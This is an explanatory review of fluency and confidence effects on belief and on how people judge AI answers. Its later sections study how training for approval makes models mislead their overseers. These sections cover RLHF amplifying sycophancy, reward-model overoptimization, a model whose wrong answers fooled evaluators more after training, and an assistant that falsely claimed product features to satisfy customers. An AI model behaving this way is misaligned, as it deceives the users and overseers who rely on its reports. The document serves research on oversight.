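| Chance of retrieving the fact (K) | Fluency first, new | Fluency first, repeated | Knowledge first, new | Knowledge first, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 36% | 22% | 24% |
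| 0.9 | 14.5% | 24% | 5.5% | 6% |

When people have no relevant knowledge, the two models produce the same result. When people have good knowledge, repetition adds 9.5 percentage points in the fluency-first model but only half a point in the knowledge-first model.

Heck and Schmidt, psychologists at Marburg, say the disagreement is about whether repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones or only more inclined to answer "true". The gap between how often a person accepts true statements and how often they accept false ones is (1 − F)K in the fluency-first model and K in the knowledge-first model. With K at 0.6, raising F from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks the gap from 54 to 48 percentage points in the fluency-first model but leaves it at 60 in the knowledge-first model.

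Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fit their data better. They concluded that people often rely on how easy a claim is to process, even when they know enough to reject it.

### A challenge to the fluency-first model

Shechter and Klauer (2025) argue in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* that this comparison put the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage. One problem is that F and G appear in the model only as F + (1 − F)G. This equals 0.6 if F is 0.2 and G is 0.5, but also if F is 0.5 and G is 0.2, so no data could determine F and G separately. Shechter and Klauer replaced them with a single baseline and a boost for repeated statements.

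The original model also assumed that people retrieve a fact equally often whether the statement they are judging is true or false. Shechter and Klauer think that falsehoods make retrieval harder. A person who knows that nocturnal animals sleep during the day will easily connect this knowledge with a true statement of that fact. The false statement that they sleep at night matches her memory less well, and even if she recalls the fact, she still has to notice the conflict. Shechter and Klauer therefore let K be lower for false statements.

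Across seven existing data sets, neither revised model fitted clearly better than the other. The fluency-first model fitted the data from children better, while the knowledge-first model was the better fit for a 2019 study with five levels of knowledge. The older data therefore can't settle whether fluency or knowledge comes first.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments with a total of 324 people to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people online rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements as true or false. A third of the statements were true, a third plausible falsehoods and a third falsehoods that hardly anyone would believe. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones.

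Shechter and Klauer compared the models using G², which measures how far a model's predictions are from the data. Zero is a perfect fit, and values above roughly 4 to 8, depending on the model, indicate a poor fit. The knowledge-first model scored 0.5 and the fluency-first model scored 30.0. Implausible statements might be harder to process from the start, or repetition might make them easier to process by a smaller amount, so Shechter and Klauer also tried a fluency-first model that allowed for both possibilities. It still fit poorly, with a G² of 12.9.

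In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful or an irrelevant cue before each statement. For example, before judging whether a glider is an airplane without an engine, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The helpful cues made them far better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. People still judged repeated statements true more often when the experimenters told them the correct answer at the time.

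The knowledge-first model again fit better than the fluency-first model, with a G² of 13.1 against 47.1, but by the usual standard neither fit. Both predict that repetition will increase belief in false statements more than in true ones, but the effect was 0.50 for true statements and 0.14 for false ones, and the latter was not statistically significant. This experiment is therefore better evidence against the fluency-first model than for the knowledge-first one.

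The first experiment also has a weakness, because both models treat the effect of repetition as a change in probabilities. In the log-odds model that Lesche and Stump fitted, repetition raises belief by fewer percentage points for statements that hardly anyone believes. The effect on implausible falsehoods could therefore be small even if people did not consult their knowledge first.

Both sides can accept that repetition raises belief in some falsehoods that people could have rejected, but they disagree about why. In the knowledge-first model, people accept these falsehoods because they fail to retrieve the fact or to notice the conflict, so a reminder that brings the fact to mind should prevent the error. In the fluency-first model, people sometimes don't use the fact at all. The new experiments make the knowledge-first model more likely, but they don't settle the matter because there are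 only two, and one fits neither model.

### Ability and thinking style

Intelligence could make the illusory truth effect larger. Someone with a good memory retains more from the first reading, which should make the statement easier to process the second time. A habit of analytic thinking might make the effect smaller by leading people to question their first impressions.

De keersmaecker and colleagues tested both ideas in seven studies with 2,196 people. They also measured need for closure (a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity), which might make people readier to accept a claim that is easy to process. Six studies used trivia and one used political headlines. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the average truth judgement of new statements from that of repeated ones, then checked whether the difference was related to the participant's scores on the other measures.

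All seven studies found an illusory truth effect, but it had no consistent relationship with any of these traits. Each Bayes factor in the table is the number of times more probable the data are if there is no relationship than if there is one.

| Trait | How the researchers measured it | Participants | Bayes factor for no relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Reasoning or verbal test | 606 | 21.0 |
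| Need for closure | Questionnaire | 207 | 10.5 |
| Intuitive thinking | Preference for intuition scale | 531 | 15.3 |
| Intuitive thinking | Experiential thinking scale | 1,074 | 10.6 |
| Analytic thinking | Preference for deliberation scale | 531 | 6.5 |
| Analytic thinking | Rational thinking scale | 1,074 | 21.0 |
| Cognitive reflection | Frederick's test or a variant | 1,258 | 7.8 |

The last row is the most surprising. People who do well on Frederick's test have resisted tempting wrong answers like 10 cents, yet repetition influenced them about as much as it did everyone else. That skill may not help much with trivia, because people usually can't check an obscure fact the way they can check their answer to a puzzle.

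Later results are mixed. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, found that need for closure and preference for deliberation were related to the size of the illusory truth effect, more clearly after ten minutes than after a week. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020) reports some evidence, from one experiment but not the next, that people who enjoy thinking hard show a larger effect, but only when the experimenters had not warned them about false information.

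Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, suspect that much of this inconsistency comes from unreliable measurement. A person's score depends on a limited number of judgements, and many of those are guesses. If she judges L repeated and L new statements, the reliability of her score is

ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2 / L)

where γ is the spread of true effects between people divided by the random variation in one person's answers. If γ is 0.4, ten statements of each kind give a reliability of 0.44, while 60 of each give 0.83.

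Four of the seven studies by De keersmaecker and colleagues used ten repeated and ten new statements. In the first, random variation in the answers alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.22. The actual standard deviation was 0.29, which implies a reliability of a little over 0.4. With a reliability of 0.44, a true correlation of 0.20 between the scores and intelligence would appear as about 0.13, even if the intelligence test had no measurement error.

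Adding participants narrows the margin of error without removing this bias, so it can make researchers more confident in a correlation that is too small. Still, with 606 people, an observed correlation of 0.13 would be about three times its standard error, so the combined studies would probably have detected it. The results make it unlikely that intelligence gives much protection, but the studies could easily have missed a small benefit.

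Some people show the reverse effect, and *The truth revisited* concludes that random variation does not explain this. Researchers have not yet found a trait that reliably identifies these people.

Differences between age groups hint that knowledge matters more than general ability. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe a study in which older adults showed a smaller repetition effect than younger ones for falsehoods they could recognise, but a similar effect for unfamiliar claims. Brashier (2018) had suggested that knowledge accumulated over a lifetime might protect older adults in this way. Another study found no relationship between age and the effect, but it used advertising claims, which people may be less able to judge from general knowledge.

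### Specialists in their own field

Very few studies have tested specialists. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) comes closest, with graduate students in biology and history. The students answered questions from both subjects and watched for errors in the wording. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were actually looking for gold.

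In Cantor and Marsh's study, students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the errors were bold and underlined, so they can't simply have skipped over the words. They probably knew these facts well and were looking for mistakes, which should have made the errors easy to catch.

The experiment did not involve repeated claims, so it does not show how much repetition affects experts. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite a study by Lin and colleagues, which found that repetition also increased belief among professional fact-checkers. But fact-checkers are experts in verification and may know little about the subject of a particular claim.

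In their large meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues say that relevant knowledge appears to make little difference to the effect, but they did not estimate the influence of knowledge or expertise. No published experiment seems to have measured whether ease of processing makes established specialists more likely to accept a flawed argument in their own field.

Conclusions about expert overseers therefore have to come from studies of other people and simpler tasks. Suppose an expert reviews 100 false claims that she has seen before. Eighty contradict facts she knows well (K = 0.9), and 20 concern new results she knows nothing about (K = 0). With F at 0.2 and G at 0.5, both models predict that she will accept 12 of the 20 claims about new results. Of the 80 claims that contradict facts she knows, the knowledge-first model predicts that she will accept about 5, and the fluency-first model predicts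 about 19.

If the knowledge-first model is right, most of her errors will be about unfamiliar claims, and she should spend her time checking those. Under the fluency-first model, most will be about things she already knows, so she would need to check claims that seem too familiar to need checking. The numbers are invented, but under either model her expertise helps least when a claim goes beyond what she knows.

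A multiple-choice test could also overstate how well an overseer's knowledge protects her. Shechter and Klauer point out that choosing between the true and false versions of a statement is easier than judging the false version alone, because the true version helps people remember the fact. An overseer often sees only one version, so she may accept a false claim even though she would have chosen the right answer on the test.

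## Do people judge AI answers by how fluent and confident they sound?

People trust an AI system's answer more when it comes with confident wording or a long explanation, even if the answer itself stays the same. It is much less clear that ease of processing is the reason, because experiments on AI answers rarely change how easy an answer is to process without also changing its length, tone or information.

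### Polish without care

Someone who writes a clear, well-organised explanation has usually spent time on it, and people who don't understand a subject often write muddled ones. Readers therefore have some reason to take polish as a sign of care. Language models weaken this connection because they can write a wrong answer as quickly and smoothly as a right one.

Like processing fluency in general, good writing is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers are well written more often than wrong ones. If a model writes nearly all its answers well, its usual accuracy may still be a good reason to believe an answer, but the quality of the prose is not an additional one.

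*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons why a model's explanation can sound more confident than the model's own probabilities warrant. Once a model has produced an answer, the text most likely to follow is text that supports it. Training on human approval may also favour long, detailed explanations, because people tend to prefer them. The paper does not test either idea.

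### Longer explanations and surer wording

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each and asked them to estimate the probability that a model's answer to each question was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that varied in how sure the models were, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

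With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about accuracy that their explanations did not convey.

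In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. They instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual probabilities. Each version was long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or just a sentence giving the answer and the level of certainty. Different people saw different versions of the explanation for the same question.

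Surer wording and longer explanations both raised participants' confidence. For length, the data favoured an increase over no difference by about 25 to one. But the extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single-sentence ones, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, which resembles a fluency effect. But a long explanation takes more effort to read than a short one, so ease of reading can't explain the result. The extra sentences may have made the answer easier to understand, or participants may have counted them as additional reasons. Steyvers and colleagues favour a version of the second possibility, in which people read superficially and take length as a sign of quality.

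Repetition may have contributed too. In one example from the paper, the ordinary explanation gives the answer in its first sentence and again in its last, while the short versions give it once. None of the experiments described here tested repetition directly by having a chatbot make the same false claim once to some people and several times to others, in replies of equal length. The trivia studies suggest that repetition would raise belief, but they mostly used statements without a named source, and people may grow suspicious of a chatbot that keeps making the same point.

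Wording affects people's judgments mainly through its tone. "I am sure that the answer is A" is about as easy to read as "I am not sure that the answer is A", but it expresses more confidence. People are usually right to take expressed confidence into account, but it misled them here because the experimenters had assigned the wording without regard to accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

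In the longer versions, changing the tone also changed the content. Asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who doubted this answer might have been responding to the error as well as the hesitant tone.

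Participants who answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers in it, but self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise.

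An assertive tone can also hide errors from people who are looking for them. In 2023 Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive responses and asked raters to mark the faults. Raters reported fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive. The assertive responses may also have been easier to read, since hedges add words and complicate sentences, but the experiment was about tone and did not isolate ease of reading.

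### What an explanation adds

A wrong answer can be persuasive even without an explanation. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported an experiment with 308 people in which adding explanations increased reliance on a model's correct and incorrect responses alike. Participants relied less on incorrect responses when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

A contradiction makes an explanation less coherent and probably harder to process, so this result could partly reflect conceptual fluency. But a contradiction is also a good reason to doubt an answer, regardless of how it feels to read, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

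In an experiment published in 2025, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked people to judge whether news headlines were true after an AI system had classified them, sometimes with an honest or deliberately deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong classification alone did. Explanations whose reasons did not logically support the classification were less convincing.

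Readers who judged only by how smoothly the prose read should have found the illogical explanations about as convincing as the others. Logic mattered, which suggests that people paid some attention to the argument. A false explanation can still convince such readers with invented facts that would support its conclusion if they were true. This effect comes from the information in the explanation, so it would be a problem even for readers unaffected by fluency.

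Other kinds of help can also make people too confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using AI explanations, retrieved passages or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgements were wrong. It was lower with the model's polished explanations alone than with retrieved passages. Participants may have trusted the passages more because they came from somewhere other than the model.

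### Accepting answers without scrutiny

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested for it with seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, in both cases with a short, confident rationale.

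In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant, which they did on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

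The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the assistant led people astray, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. If the people who did not consult the assistant on a problem did as well as those working alone, then those who did consult it, and received a wrong answer, were right about 19% of the time:

(31.5 − 0.472 × 45.8) / 0.528 ≈ 19

where 0.528 is the share of these problems on which people consulted it. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have solved 45.8%, wrong advice cost them about 27 correct answers in every 100. On most of the other problems where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

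Having the assistant also made people more confident. After the test, their average confidence in their answers was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence did not reliably fall as people received wrong advice on more problems, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data were compatible with a fall of almost three percentage points for each additional problem.

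The third experiment, with 450 people online, gives clearer evidence because participants rated their confidence after every problem. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the assistant was available and 77.5% on a problem without it. Each additional ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. But participants were about equally confident whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong, even though they solved 74.4% of the problems when it was right and only 37.7% when it was wrong.

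Shaw and Nave attribute this behaviour partly to the assistant's fluent, confident answers, but they never varied fluency or tone. People might also have followed the assistant because they trusted it or wanted to save effort. In the first experiment, participants with one standard deviation more trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. They rated their trust after the test, though, so using the assistant may have affected their ratings.

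Fluency may also have mattered because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents would have seen the assistant give the same answer, which might have strengthened her feeling of rightness. The experiments did not record people's first answers, so this is a guess.

More intelligent participants were better protected here than in the research on repetition, perhaps because people can check the answer to a puzzle but not an obscure fact. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer.

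GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026. That matters less because the experimenters decided which answers it gave. But people used to more accurate systems may have more reason to trust an assistant, and could follow its mistakes more often.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In a related set of experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The questions did not suggest a tempting answer, and participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions.

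In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The result was similar when the researchers showed the model's advice automatically. With no money at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without the advice and 1% with it.

One experiment also measured confidence. Without the model and with no money at stake, people were 29.6% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. With the model, confidence rose to 75.9% and accuracy fell to 10%. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers or missed ones they would have found without the model. Small payments for accuracy made people consult the model less and get more answers right, but most of the overconfidence remained.

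Trust in the model could by itself explain these results. A participant who believes that models like this one are right about three-quarters of the time should be about 75% confident in its answer, however easy the answer is to read. She had no way to learn from the experiment that this model was unreliable about turtles. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people trusted the model, found it easier to commit to an answer once one was available, or took its fluency as a sign of truth.

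The questions were also unusual. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments show how people respond to a model on questions it gets wrong, but provide little evidence of how often current models make such errors.

### When people know that a machine wrote it

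People can also trust a text less when they are told it came from an AI system. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label said AI had generated them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

This experiment separates trust from fluency better than most because the label changed what people believed about the source but left the headline as easy to read as before. It also shows that distrust can be as indiscriminate as trust, since the label lowered belief in true headlines too. Distrust of AI also doesn't protect people when they don't realise that a text came from AI.

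Participants in the two sets of experiments on wrong advice knew they were consulting an AI system but still followed it. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research finding that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks, but use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. People may therefore distrust AI as a writer of news but rely on it for a puzzle, particularly if nobody tells them when it is wrong.

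### When a model's stated confidence is informative

If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, people would be right to go by how sure it sounded. Researchers test this by asking the model for a number. They often summarise the results as the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

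where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 30 (60%) right, and gives another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, the error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 percentage points.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models that anyone can download. The table shows the models' results on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten possible answers each. The last column uses the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer instead of the confidence it stated in words.

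| Model | Answers correct | Error of stated confidence | Error of internal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 78.3 points | 49.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 67.3 points | 31.5 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 60.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 62.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 70.7 points | 12.5 points |

All five models stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. Gemma, for example, was right about one time in six but stated roughly 94% confidence. On easier tests, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than internal probability, so the problem was greatest where the models were least accurate.

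A more capable model can give much more useful confidence scores. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and discarded one that was disputed. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.937 for Claude and 0.956 for DeepSeek, so both models usually gave higher confidence scores to their right answers than to their wrong ones. These estimates are imprecise because Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine.

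The confidence ratings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Rewording the request while keeping the answers fixed moved the ratings by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. This pushed the ratings for 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, which could change whether an overseer checks those answers.

DeepSeek's confidence was less helpful when it wrote short biographical claims. It averaged 91.9% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83.0% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. The gap is a rough estimate because only five claims were contradicted. Still, a wrong claim given with 83% confidence would seem trustworthy to most readers.

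In these studies, models gave their confidence as a number, but people using a chatbot usually see only its prose. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the prose can leave out much of the information in the number. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, unless someone has checked that the particular model's wording varies with its accuracy on similar questions.

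Asking the same model again may not help much either. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. All three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement between answers predicted accuracy less well than stated confidence did. Answers from the same model can share a misconception, so they are not independent evidence.

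## How could a persuasive superhuman system exploit the cues its overseers rely on?

An AI system can mislead its overseers even if nobody designed it to. If people approve of an answer partly because it is clear, coherent and confident, training a system to win their approval strengthens those qualities whether or not its answers are correct. The problem could be worst with a superhuman system, one more capable than its overseers at the task they are judging, because they are least able to find its mistakes themselves.

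### The argument in steps

An overseer has limited time and knowledge, so she has to accept some answers that she has only partly checked. Checking every line of a long program would save her little time over writing it herself, and if the work is beyond her ability, she may not be able to check it at all.

When an overseer checks only part of an answer, she judges the rest by impressions, such as how sure the wording sounds, how long the explanation is, or how well the answer fits what she already believes. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, sure wording and long explanations raised people's confidence in answers.

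Developers train the system on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the system so that its answers score higher. The comparisons record which answer people liked, but not whether they liked it for being right or for sounding right. Developers can also have a system write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to sway the audience.

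Training for approval discourages the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors therefore tend to be convincing, and approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The Bayesian condition for trusting ease is then barely met, because wrong answers come to feel right nearly as often as correct ones.

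The argument fails if any step is false, for example if overseers can test each answer or if the most appealing answers are nearly always the correct ones.

### Selection without intent

A system that deceives deliberately has some representation of the truth and gives a false answer because it predicts that the overseer will believe it. Selection can produce misleading answers without that representation or prediction. If shoppers always choose the reddest apples, growers will end up with redder varieties, even if nobody intends to mislead shoppers about the taste.

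Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how selection affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. If a system writes N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the share of answers with any given trait changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 for a draft with the trait and 0 for one without it, and U is the share of the system's drafts that score no higher than this one. The covariance is positive when drafts with the trait are especially common among the top scorers.

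Suppose 20% of a system's drafts agree with a user's mistaken belief, and these drafts are spread evenly over the higher-scoring half of all drafts. Keeping the higher-scoring of two drafts raises the share that agree to 30%, and keeping the highest-scoring of a large number raises it to 40%. If none of the system's drafts agreed with the mistake, selection would leave the share at zero. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF training.

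An overseer who accepts a wrong answer is misled however the model came to produce it, but the origin of the behaviour may matter for detecting it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on a model that became misleading through ordinary feedback training.

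### A model of choosing the most approved answer

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much selection for approval can improve an answer. Suppose an overseer's approval of an answer is the sum of its quality, Q, and its appeal, F, which is everything else she likes about it. Q and F are independent and follow bell curves. The system writes 100 answers, and the overseer keeps the one she approves of most.

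The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.51 standard deviations above the average, on average. Quality and appeal share the rise in approval in proportion to their variances, so

rise in quality = 2.51 × var(Q) / SD(Q + F)

If quality (Q) and appeal (F) both have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and quality and appeal each rise by 1.77. If appeal has a standard deviation of 3, the sum has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. Quality then rises by only 0.79, while appeal rises by 7.1. The overseer's approval rises by 7.9 instead of 3.5, but the quality of the answer she chooses improves less than half as much.

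Quality and appeal may also be correlated. Understanding a subject helps a writer explain it clearly, which would make the correlation positive. It would be negative if honest answers contained more doubts and qualifications that readers disliked. With a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

rise in quality = 2.51 × [var(Q) + ρ × SD(Q) × SD(F)] / SD(Q + F)

where SD(Q + F) now also depends on ρ. In the table, quality always has a standard deviation of 1.

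| Standard deviation of appeal | Correlation | Rise in quality | Rise in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 7.30 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.47 | 7.11 |

A positive correlation between appeal and quality recovers most of the lost quality, but a negative one can make the selected answers worse than randomly chosen ones. When appeal varies three times as much as quality, this happens if the correlation is below −1/3.

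Quality never falls in the independent version, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same result for a reward that equals the true reward plus random noise. In its experiments, however, the true reward eventually fell during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that those experiments used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators, so the "true" reward was artificial. Still, a constant correlation between quality and appeal can't make quality rise and then fall. The relation would have to change, perhaps because quality increases with appeal in ordinary answers but not in the highest-scoring ones.

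The bell curve is also a favourable assumption, because it makes extreme values rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward contains extreme errors often enough, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training. The reward models they measured did not seem to have errors of this kind, but they warn that future models might.

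### An early test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training has this effect on people, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small language model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. In the second, another small model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, which averaged 34 tests.

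For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

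Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgements. The table compares answers from before and after training. The last column shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, for questions that the model got wrong both times.

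| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. For the Chatbot Arena version, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell 1.8 points while approval rose 9.4 points. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two options.

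Carelessness does not explain the evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes whether the answers came from before or after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Fluency seems to explain only some of this. In the reading task, training made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so coherence may have helped persuade evaluators. But the wrong programs became harder to read, and evaluators still approved them more often because the programs passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. A quick test can also mislead evaluators if the training reward resembles it.

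### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and dispute its findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could not assess whether answers were correct. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

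Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the model did little better than chance, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if similar problems explained most of the programming result.

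In a reply included there, the researchers who ran the original experiment say that cutting long inputs is common when computing power is limited. They say they withheld the passages from the reward models on purpose, because real evaluators often lack the time to check long references.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard feedback training has effects of this size, but not the finding that people who had the whole passage still accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. In terms of the illustration, the reward hardly reflected differences in quality, so training selected almost entirely for appeal. The experiment is therefore most relevant to tasks where neither the system nor the people training it can tell whether an answer is right. A superhuman system might know the answer when its overseers do not, which would be an important difference.

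### Later evidence on training for approval

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested small language models as shopping assistants that had information about whether the cheapest product offered the feature a customer wanted. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

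| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Suppose half the products have the feature, and the assistant has information about which ones do. Before the assistant's training, a customer can be 88% sure that a product has the feature when the assistant tells her it does. After training, she can be only 59% sure, although the assistant makes this claim more often.

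Liang and colleagues also measured whether the model's claims followed its internal probabilities. Consistently asserting what it rated as false would suggest lying, while claims with little relation to its probabilities would indicate indifference to the truth. They found that training mainly made the model less likely to report the truth, without making it much worse at recognising it. This fits the idea that training can favour misleading claims without the model intending to deceive. However, the result relies on another AI system's classification of the claims, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, which encourages good news unusually directly.

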